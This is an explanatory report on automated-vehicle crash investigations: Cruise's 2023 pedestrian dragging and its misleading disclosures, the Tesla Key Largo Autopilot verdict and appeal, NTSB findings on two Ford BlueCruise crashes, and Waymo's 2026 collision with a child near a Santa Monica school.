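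The robotaxi then hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. About a twentieth of a second later it pulled away, reached 7.7 mph, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first contact.

The counterfactual test gives different answers for the whole event and for the dragging. Applied to the whole event, it favors Cruise, because without the Nissan the robotaxi would not have hit the woman or dragged her. Quinn Emanuel correctly wrote that the accident "would never have occurred but for a human hit-and-run driver". To explain the dragging, the test has to leave in place everything that had already happened. Once the woman was under the stationary robotaxi, she would not have been dragged if it had stayed where it was. By then the Nissan was standing still and had no influence on what the robotaxi did next.

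The Nissan's driver was therefore an outside cause of the first harm, but not an outside actor, because the driver never had any control over the robotaxi. The dragging, however, came from a defect in Cruise's system. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said only that the second movement "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

### Whether the robotaxi could have missed her

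The robotaxi's sensors had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds. While she was crossing its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a critique of both reports by a Carnegie Mellon safety engineer, points out that California law requires drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

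Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan suggested that they would collide. But the software only checked whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her intermittently and eventually registered only that something occupied the space ahead. It commanded braking a quarter of a second before contact, which slowed the robotaxi by about half a mile per hour.

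Exponent's own figures suggest that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her, although Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. It calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in its lane. No system reacts instantly, so one that waited for her to land would probably still have hit her, but at a lower speed. However, the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before contact, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, which left about 2.1 seconds to detect that collision and command braking. A robotaxi programmed to brake hard when a car hits someone in the next lane would have stopped before reaching her.

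A human driver would have found this harder. Exponent estimated that drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have met the same deadline. Exponent fairly concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her. Cruise went further when it published the reports, saying its car "unavoidably struck her".

### Why it moved off

Exponent could explain the second movement step by step:

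- After a collision, Cruise's software estimated how severe it was, partly from where on the car the impact had occurred. Hitting a person head-on should have led to an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response, which was to pull over out of traffic.
- To locate the impact, the software used its tracking data from just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could see only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
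- The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end. But its digital map had the edge of that lane wrongly labelled, so the software did not accept the position and drove on to find another.
- One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but never identified them or tracked them.
- Her body resisted the car's movement and a wheel began to spin. About six seconds after first contact, the software registered a mismatch between the wheels' speeds as a malfunction and brought the car to a halt. It had not recognised that anyone was there. Without the malfunction, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

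Exponent called the car's mistaking the collision for a side impact the root cause of the second movement, and the map error a contributing factor. The counterfactual test doesn't support that ranking, since correcting either error would probably have kept the car still, so both belong under the same AND gate on a fault tree. Neither is a root cause in NASA's sense. The underlying condition was a design that let the car move after hitting a person before anyone had checked where that person was. Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault, so the car was behaving as designed. Exponent also observed that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking.

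Cruise's *remote assistance* staff, contractors in Arizona who could see through a car's cameras and respond to its requests for help but not drive it, connected to the robotaxi within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for remote confirmation. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a while, and Cruise was being heavily criticized in public for robotaxis that stopped and obstructed traffic. Koopman suggests that this pressure may have shaped the design. If so, Cruise reduced a common nuisance but increased a rare and much worse danger, much as Uber did when it suppressed braking to avoid false alarms.

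### What Cruise knew and what it told people

Some of the people working for Cruise knew about the dragging that night. According to notes from an internal review, a remote assistance operator said "you could see and hear the bumps". A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and found skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi. This information did not reach Cruise's managers, who were busy correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this on an internal channel. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where it was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45.

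Quinn Emanuel reconstructed what Cruise then told each audience on 3 October:

| Audience | What Cruise provided | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists, from the early hours until the afternoon | A video that ended around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" afterwards | The second movement, which made the statement false |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | A spoken summary and a video that kept cutting out; the full video by upload at 1:40 p.m. | Any mention of the dragging |
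| DMV, 11:30 a.m. | A spoken summary and a video; Cruise and the DMV disagree about which version | Any clear mention of the dragging |
| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m. | A summary by telephone; Cruise's employee recalls offering the video, and the CPUC's analyst denies it | Any mention of the dragging |
| NHTSA, written report, 2:37 p.m. | An account of the collision | The dragging, although the rules required "post-crash details" |
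| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, played several times without a fault | Nothing, once the officials had asked about the movement |

Cruise filed a second written report to NHTSA on 10 October, stating that there were "no updates". In its third report, in early November, Cruise disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

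### A lie or a failure to volunteer

Quinn Emanuel attributed most of these omissions to poor judgement. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video to regulators, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. When the connection failed, or regulators asked nothing, staff did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel called this "a fundamentally flawed approach", but concluded that the evidence reviewed so far "does not establish" that employees set out to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon and showed it to city officials, so hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense. The DMV did learn of it from another agency.

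Some evidence points the other way. In notes from Cruise's preparation for the NHTSA meeting, its deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The engineer presenting the video to NHTSA paused it at the impact to answer questions and never restarted it, according to at least two people there. A Cruise lawyer who attended wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. According to a second-hand account, one of the Cruise participants said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV meeting. Quinn Emanuel replied, fairly, that relief afterwards does not prove there was a plan. But by then Cruise's staff had reason to think the regulators had missed the most important fact, and whatever they had intended that morning, they chose not to call back and explain it.

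Cruise's dealings with journalists are harder to excuse. Its communications staff drafted the "complete stop" statement shortly after midnight, when they believed it. They were still giving it to reporters that afternoon, after senior members of the team had learned that the car had moved. CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press", which may justify saying nothing but doesn't justify repeating a false statement. This is the nearest thing to a deliberate lie in Quinn Emanuel's findings.

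Cruise's written report to NHTSA described the crash but left out the dragging that followed. Because the form asked what happened after the crash, a reader would assume that nothing much had happened. That made the omission almost as misleading as a lie. A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the report and sent it to the communications director and the deputy general counsel for approval. Koopman notes that both approved it. The deputy general counsel had called the car's movement the biggest issue that morning. Some Cruise staff told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision itself, but Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading of the rules.

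The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announces a November 2024 settlement in which Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". This goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier but does not strictly contradict it. An intent to influence an investigation is broader than an intent to deceive, and a company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial. Still, the admission makes it hard to describe the written report as only a failure to volunteer information.

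### The consequences

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California. It said that the car's behaviour raised safety concerns and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Koopman thinks the poor communication was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down, but the safety concerns would have remained even if Cruise had explained everything.

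Cruise had kept its cars running in the meantime. The day after the crash, its engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they could correct the software. The chief executive called the crash an "edge case" (an extremely rare situation), and he and the chief operating officer decided against grounding it. By 27 October, Cruise had paused driverless operations everywhere. On 2 November it filed a recall of 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car stationary after hitting the woman. The chief executive resigned, ten other employees connected with the regulatory briefings left, and in December Cruise announced that it was cutting 24 per cent of its workforce.

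In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for withholding information. Fortune (2024) reported the following month that the fine could reach $1.5 million and that Cruise had offered $75,000. In a separate case, *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian crash* (2024) reports that NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports. Cruise accepted the fine in a consent order, which settles an agency's case without a trial. The criminal settlement in November added $500,000 (Claims Journal, 2024). It was a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it if the company keeps to the terms for three years. Cruise had to cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it annually.

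In December 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was probably not the only reason. But Cruise had lost its permit in its home city and most of its senior managers, which hurt it far more than the $2 million in federal fines.

### An inquiry paid for by its subject

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October 2023, the day after the suspension, to investigate on behalf of Cruise and General Motors. The Fortune article also reported that the Justice Department was already investigating when the findings came out. The client therefore had a strong interest in a finding that nobody had intended to mislead.

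Several things offset this interest. Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents, and it reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Its most important evidence was messages written at the time, which it quoted even when they were embarrassing. It found against its client on the reporting rules and described the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound". Cruise gave up part of its legal right to keep the findings confidential and published them, so outsiders could check the reasoning. Federal investigators later conducted their own inquiry, and their account matches Quinn Emanuel's on the dragging, the failed video and the missing details in the written reports.

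Quinn Emanuel also did not interview any regulators, so its account of the disputed DMV meeting rests mainly on the recollections and documents of Cruise's side. A forensic check of the engineer's computer could not establish which video he had played. Quinn Emanuel did not learn until after Cruise's layoffs in December that two remote assistance operators had seen the crash. One declined an interview and the other did not respond. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw. Quinn Emanuel wrote that it knew of no conclusive evidence that any Cruise "employee" had known of the dragging that night, apart from the contractor's photographs and videos. Koopman warns that a similar statement about who had seen the remote assistance data is easy to misread, because the people in Arizona were contractors.

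The investigations' narrow scope was a more serious limitation. Quinn Emanuel left the safety of Cruise's cars to engineers, and Exponent left out Cruise's overall safety systems and culture. Neither examined in public how Cruise had come to approve a car that could move off after hitting someone, who had weighed the risk, or whether anyone had objected. In the Uber case, the NTSB's questions about the company's management led to its most useful findings. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee that they were complete. The NTSB also depended on Uber's data, but it decided for itself what to investigate. Exponent's published analysis had large parts blacked out to protect business secrets, including most of the section on the car's response after the collision.

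Koopman, who had no outside funding for his critique, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. That is a good rule for the claims that helped Cruise, such as the unavoidable first impact and the lack of intent. It is too suspicious of the damaging passages, which Cruise had no reason to invent. However, much of the blame fell on managers who had already left, so accepting it was less damaging to the remaining leadership than it might have been. Koopman worked from the two reports, so he could challenge their reasoning but not check the underlying data.

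## Crashes under driver assistance: Tesla in Key Largo, 2019, and Ford in 2024

Many car owners now do a version of the job that Uber gave Vasquez in Tempe. *Driver assistance* steers and controls speed while a human must supervise. In one study of nine carmakers, 54 per cent of the 2023 models had automatic lane-centring, which does the steering. These drivers get no three-week training course, and no employer checks video of them at the wheel.

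Driver assistance takes over the tasks that keep a driver occupied and leaves the driver to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) defines *overreliance* as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. It cites a survey in which owners said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and thought this safer than doing them while driving by hand. Between 12 and 52 per cent of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the company's driver assistance system, Autopilot, had been on for 37 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands turning the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

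It is doubtful that driver assistance prevents enough crashes to justify this risk. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared older Nissans and BMWs that had driver assistance with similar cars that had only collision warnings and automatic braking, and found no difference in crash rates. After a crash, an investigator can truthfully name an inattentive driver as a cause, and often also a company whose design made inattention easy.

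### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died and he was severely injured.

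Her family and Angulo sued Tesla, and a federal jury in Miami heard the two cases together in the summer of 2025. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). Tesla said he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and oversold it, though they did not claim that McGee was blameless. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told jurors that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*). McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much and had expected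 it to warn him and brake.

McGee's pressing the accelerator is strong evidence against any claim that Autopilot malfunctioned, because a driver who does so overrides the software's choice of speed. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Autopilot made him careless. That claim depends on whether he would have bent down for a phone while approaching a junction at 62 mph in a car he knew could not steer itself. The answer is not obvious, because drivers of ordinary cars also reach for their phones. No log can settle the question, and McGee's own account may be biased by his understandable wish to share the blame.

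The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, dates the verdict to 1 August 2025. Jurors valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla owed only its share of that. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts that share at $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim and were not reduced to match Tesla's share of responsibility. Together these amounts make up the $243 million in the headlines.

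Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Several outside groups have filed arguments there. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Both groups have an interest in the outcome.

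The attorneys general of the circuit's three states want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The effect of that limit would depend on which damages the court counts. If it counts only Tesla's $42.6 million share, the limit would be about $128 million, which would reduce the award by $72 million. If it counts the plaintiffs' total losses, the limit would be $387 million and the award would stand.

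The plaintiffs told the court in September 2026 that jurors had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still pursuing its appeal and blaming the crash on McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

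### What Ford's system was built to ignore

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph within nine days of each other, killing three people. Both were using BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways that Ford calls Blue Zones. The NTSB published its findings on both crashes in March 2026. It had Ford's design documents and records from the cars, so the engineering is much clearer than in Key Largo.

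BlueCruise combines lane-centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford's reason was that at long range the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard by mistake endangers the traffic behind. Uber had suppressed emergency braking for a similar reason.

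A separate system, automatic emergency braking, was meant to brake for obstacles that the cruise control ignored. It required high confidence from the camera and radar together, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. Both crashes happened in those conditions, so the driver was the only protection, as the operator had been in Tempe.

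Ford's owner's manual did not tell drivers that the cruise control would not slow for stopped vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. It told them to keep their eyes on the road and warned that detection might be worse at night, but it also said that emergency braking could detect vehicles up to the car's top speed. Somebody who had read the whole manual could reasonably have expected the car to try to slow down.

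A camera on the steering column tracked drivers' eyes to keep them attentive. If a driver looked away from the road for five seconds straight, the car sounded or displayed an alert, and it eventually braked if the driver ignored further warnings. But looking at the road for a fifth of a second reset the timer, so a driver who kept glancing up just before the five seconds ran out could watch the road only about 4 per cent of the time without triggering an alert. At 75 mph, a car covers about 550 feet in five seconds.

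### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, one of the Fords was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit was 70. It hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver to be drunk. The NTSB could not determine why he had stopped, though alcohol may have been the reason.

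The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was visible for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Ford's driver told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". He had been following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station, and he told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road.

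The eye-tracking record contradicts his account. The car had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, a total of one second. (An earlier passage in the NTSB's report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, which seems to be the length of the longest glance.) Each glance reset the timer, and the system classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

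An attentive driver would very probably have avoided the Honda, so the driver's distraction passes the counterfactual test. The case against the braking system rests on an NTSB calculation, which uses a US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029. The standard will require automatic braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and to activate at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB assumed that a car meeting the standard would begin to brake 146 feet away, the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. A car travelling at 74 mph would then slow to about 39 mph before hitting the Honda, which would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The assumption is generous, because the standard does not say how much a car travelling faster than 62 mph must slow down.

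The effect of stricter monitoring is harder to judge. The NTSB wants systems that add up short glances, and such a system would have detected that this driver was barely watching the road. But he had already received two alerts in half a minute, and each made him look back at the road only briefly. Another alert might have worked no better unless the car also slowed down.

### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed both men, the Prius's driver as he stood beside the Elantra and the Elantra's driver as he was getting out.

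The Ford's 23-year-old driver told police she had been drinking. Three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in her blood serum. Serum holds more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided by 1.2, then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, assuming a rate of 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour. This put her blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19, roughly twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. Another test found signs of cannabis, but nobody could tell how recently she had used it.

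The eye-tracking record shows her looking straight ahead for the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her holding a dark, rectangular object just above the steering wheel with her thumb wrapped around it. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. The monitoring system could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Without the photograph, the eye-tracking record would have suggested that she was not distracted.

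The Ford's sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of 0. Emergency braking required a score of 5. Another car had just swerved around the Elantra and may have hidden it from the sensors until shortly before the crash. The BlueCruise module recorded only the last two seconds before the crash, so the NTSB could not work out when that car moved aside.

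Speed mattered more here than in San Antonio. The road curved, and a driver could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, which gave about five seconds at the Ford's speed and nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. Emergency braking would also have been more likely to help at the limit. Ford offered a setting that adjusted the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it and could set it to run up to 20 mph over. The car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, so the setting could have allowed 75 mph if the software relied on the map, or 65 mph if the camera had read the work-zone signs. The car did not record whether the setting was on or which limit it had detected, so investigators could not test whether the setting made any difference.

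### How much overreliance explains

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation and disengagement from driving. In Philadelphia, it attributed this to the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by the driver's phone, which it again traced to overreliance and misuse.

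The NTSB named Ford's technology among the contributing factors in both crashes. In San Antonio, the factors were the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the road. In Philadelphia, they were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed control properly with BlueCruise. This is a real change from Tempe, where the NTSB left Uber's software out of its causal statement.

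There is good evidence of overreliance in the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, he looked mostly at a screen after two alerts, and he knew that BlueCruise was on. The NTSB took this to mean that he understood the system's limitations, but the evidence doesn't establish that, given what the manual left out. However, even a driver who wrongly expects his car to brake for obstacles is supposed to watch the road.

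The evidence for overreliance is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB inferred it from one alert 26 seconds before the crash and from the way the driver probably held her phone to avoid further alerts. The agency never interviewed her and could not determine how much she had used the car, yet it stated that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor. A drunk driver might well look at her phone in a car with no automation. BlueCruise probably made this easier, because she could hold the phone in front of her without steering, but her drinking and speed explain much of the crash without it.

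Ford emphasised the drivers' role, saying that one was drunk (Shepardson) and that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (KVIA). The second statement is accurate, and would have been for Uber's car too, but the fault the NTSB described was in the design. NHTSA, which can order recalls, had three investigations of BlueCruise pending.

### Evidence in the manufacturer's hands

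The San Antonio driver's word could be checked only because the Ford had recorded his eyes. But Ford held most of the keys to that record:

| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Who retrieved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, braking and steering for 5 seconds | The same | Police |
| Eye-tracking module | Gaze for 5 seconds and one photograph | The same | Ford, using a special tool from its supplier |
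| BlueCruise module | Nothing | 2 seconds of detections before the crash, and small images | Ford |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Stops 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from that trip | Ford |
| Alert data sent to Ford | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before | Alert 26 seconds before | Ford |

The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Ford cooperated, and much of what it handed over was unflattering to the company. The BlueCruise module from the San Antonio crash was empty, however, and Ford suggested that the crash might have cut the electrical power needed to save the data. The NTSB could question this only because police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, which meant the car still had some power. The module could have lost power while the lights kept theirs, so the video does not disprove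 Ford's suggestion, but the missing data remained unexplained.

The plaintiffs in the Benavides case said the Model S had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data within minutes of the crash. Tesla told them it did not have the key data. A forensic expert they hired recovered it from the car's computer, and they used it to argue that the software had detected obstacles ahead. They accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla acknowledged that it had been wrong but said it was an honest mistake.

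The recovered data does not show which of them was right about Tesla's motives. A large company can overlook a file it holds, or not look very hard for one that might lose it a lawsuit. The expert did establish that a manufacturer's statement that data does not exist needs checking, like any other statement by an interested party. Nobody outside Tesla could have checked its statement if the car's computer had been scrapped or overwritten.

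Investigators can protect themselves in three ways. The first is to secure the evidence early, by removing the computers from the wreck and, on the same day, asking the manufacturer in writing to preserve everything the car transmitted. A company that does not know about a crash has no reason to stop its routine deletions. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

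The second is to keep custody records, which list everyone who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. For digital files, the investigator also calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, so anyone can later check whether a copy matches the original. But a hash cannot show whether the file was complete when the company handed it over.

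The third is to let others read the evidence. An investigator who receives only the company's decoded summary has to trust the company's choice of what to decode. With the original file and the tool that reads it, a second expert can look for what the first one missed. Manufacturers have reasons to encrypt these files, since they contain trade secrets and a detailed record of where people go. A court or safety board can protect both by limiting which outsiders see the file.

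A legal requirement to record whether driver assistance was on could make this much easier. US rules require the airbag module to record basic facts such as speed, but no rule requires a car to record the status of driver assistance. The NTSB first asked for such a requirement in 2017, after the Williston crash. The Department of Transportation and NHTSA did not create one, and NHTSA dropped a planned rule in 2025. The European Union requires new cars to record the status of all their safety systems before a crash.

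Differences in the crash data manufacturers collect also distort the national statistics. NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes and Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, which is how the company learned of 83 per cent of its cases, while Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had opened. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of all reports, partly because it knows more about its own crashes. A regulator that compared the raw totals would therefore penalise Tesla for collecting more data.

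In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to notify the manufacturer of reportable crashes and to record whether the system was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. It also asked for driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, recognises a phone held in the line of sight, and gives alerts often enough to keep drivers watching the road. It asked Ford to make the same monitoring improvements in its new cars, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for the whole industry, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can do. The NTSB cannot order these changes.

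### A jury's percentages and a safety board's causes

The Miami jury assigned percentages of fault, whereas the NTSB listed factors that contributed to the Ford crashes. These findings are easy to confuse because both seem to show how much each party contributed to a crash.

The Key Largo jury's finding that Tesla was 33 per cent responsible compares how far Tesla and McGee each fell short of what the law expected of them, so that the damages could be divided. It does not mean that Tesla caused a third of the crash. On the jury's view of the facts, the crash required both McGee's inattention and Tesla's design (an AND gate), so neither caused a measurable share of it. Shares can be measured when the contributions add up, as when two factories release 33 and 67 tonnes of the same chemical into a river.

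A jury also considers only the parties and claims that the lawyers present, and it does not explain its verdict. Nobody can tell from "33 per cent" whether jurors objected to Autopilot's name, the roads where Tesla allowed it, or its weak monitoring, so an engineer trying to prevent the next crash would not know what to change. The NTSB explains its findings and can criticise anyone, including a regulator that nobody is suing. But the family of the Honda's driver could not learn from its causal statement whether Ford owed them anything, because the statement lists the Ford's driver first and Ford's system second without saying how much each contributed.

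This difference matters to the appeal. A pro-business legal group argues that a $200 million punishment makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible (Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026)). But the jury's percentages only compare the two parties' responsibility, and a company can be the lesser cause of a death and still have done something that deserves punishment. Only the group's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, could defeat the award. It depends on what Tesla knew about how drivers used Autopilot and what it told them.

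## The child struck by a Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026, and the comparison with a human driver

On 23 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that an attentive human driver would have hit her at more than twice the speed. The Key Largo jurors could weigh Tesla's conduct against that of a real driver, but a driverless car has none, so a company that wants to show its car did well has to compare it with an imaginary one.

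### What happened on 24th Street

The NTSB published its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), on 3 March. Its investigators had video from the car and a school surveillance camera. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the elementary school on Pearl Street and had nobody on board. It turned left into 24th Street and headed north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front, and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, which stood between her and the approaching Waymo.

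The car braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the side of the road and reported minor injuries that did not need an ambulance. One of Waymo's remote assistance agents, in Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, whereas Cruise's robotaxi had moved off before anyone looked.

Other early accounts differ in detail. Police first put the crash at about 7:40 a.m. and reported no injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle*. In NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV instead of through a queue, and there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In either account, a driver would have seen a line of cars outside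 a school at drop-off time, any of which might have been letting out a child.

The NTSB placed the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit, so the car was within the limit when it hit her. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, an article on a local news site, argues that it had probably been speeding moments earlier. This is possible, since a car travelling at 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds. But the car had recently turned at a junction and may still have been accelerating. Gentle acceleration is enough to go from 15 to 17 mph within 30 feet, and the NTSB has not published the car's speed where the 15 mph zone ended. Newton also wrote that the NTSB had found no evidence of speeding and had confirmed that the car slowed significantly. Neither finding is in the preliminary report,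 which gives no impact speed.

### How Waymo built its human driver

The impact speed comes from Waymo. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a blog post published five days after the crash, the company said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the human-driven car would have had more than five times as much energy at impact.

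Waymo did not name the model or give its inputs. It was probably NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict" and which the company had used since at least 2022. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo's engineers use it:

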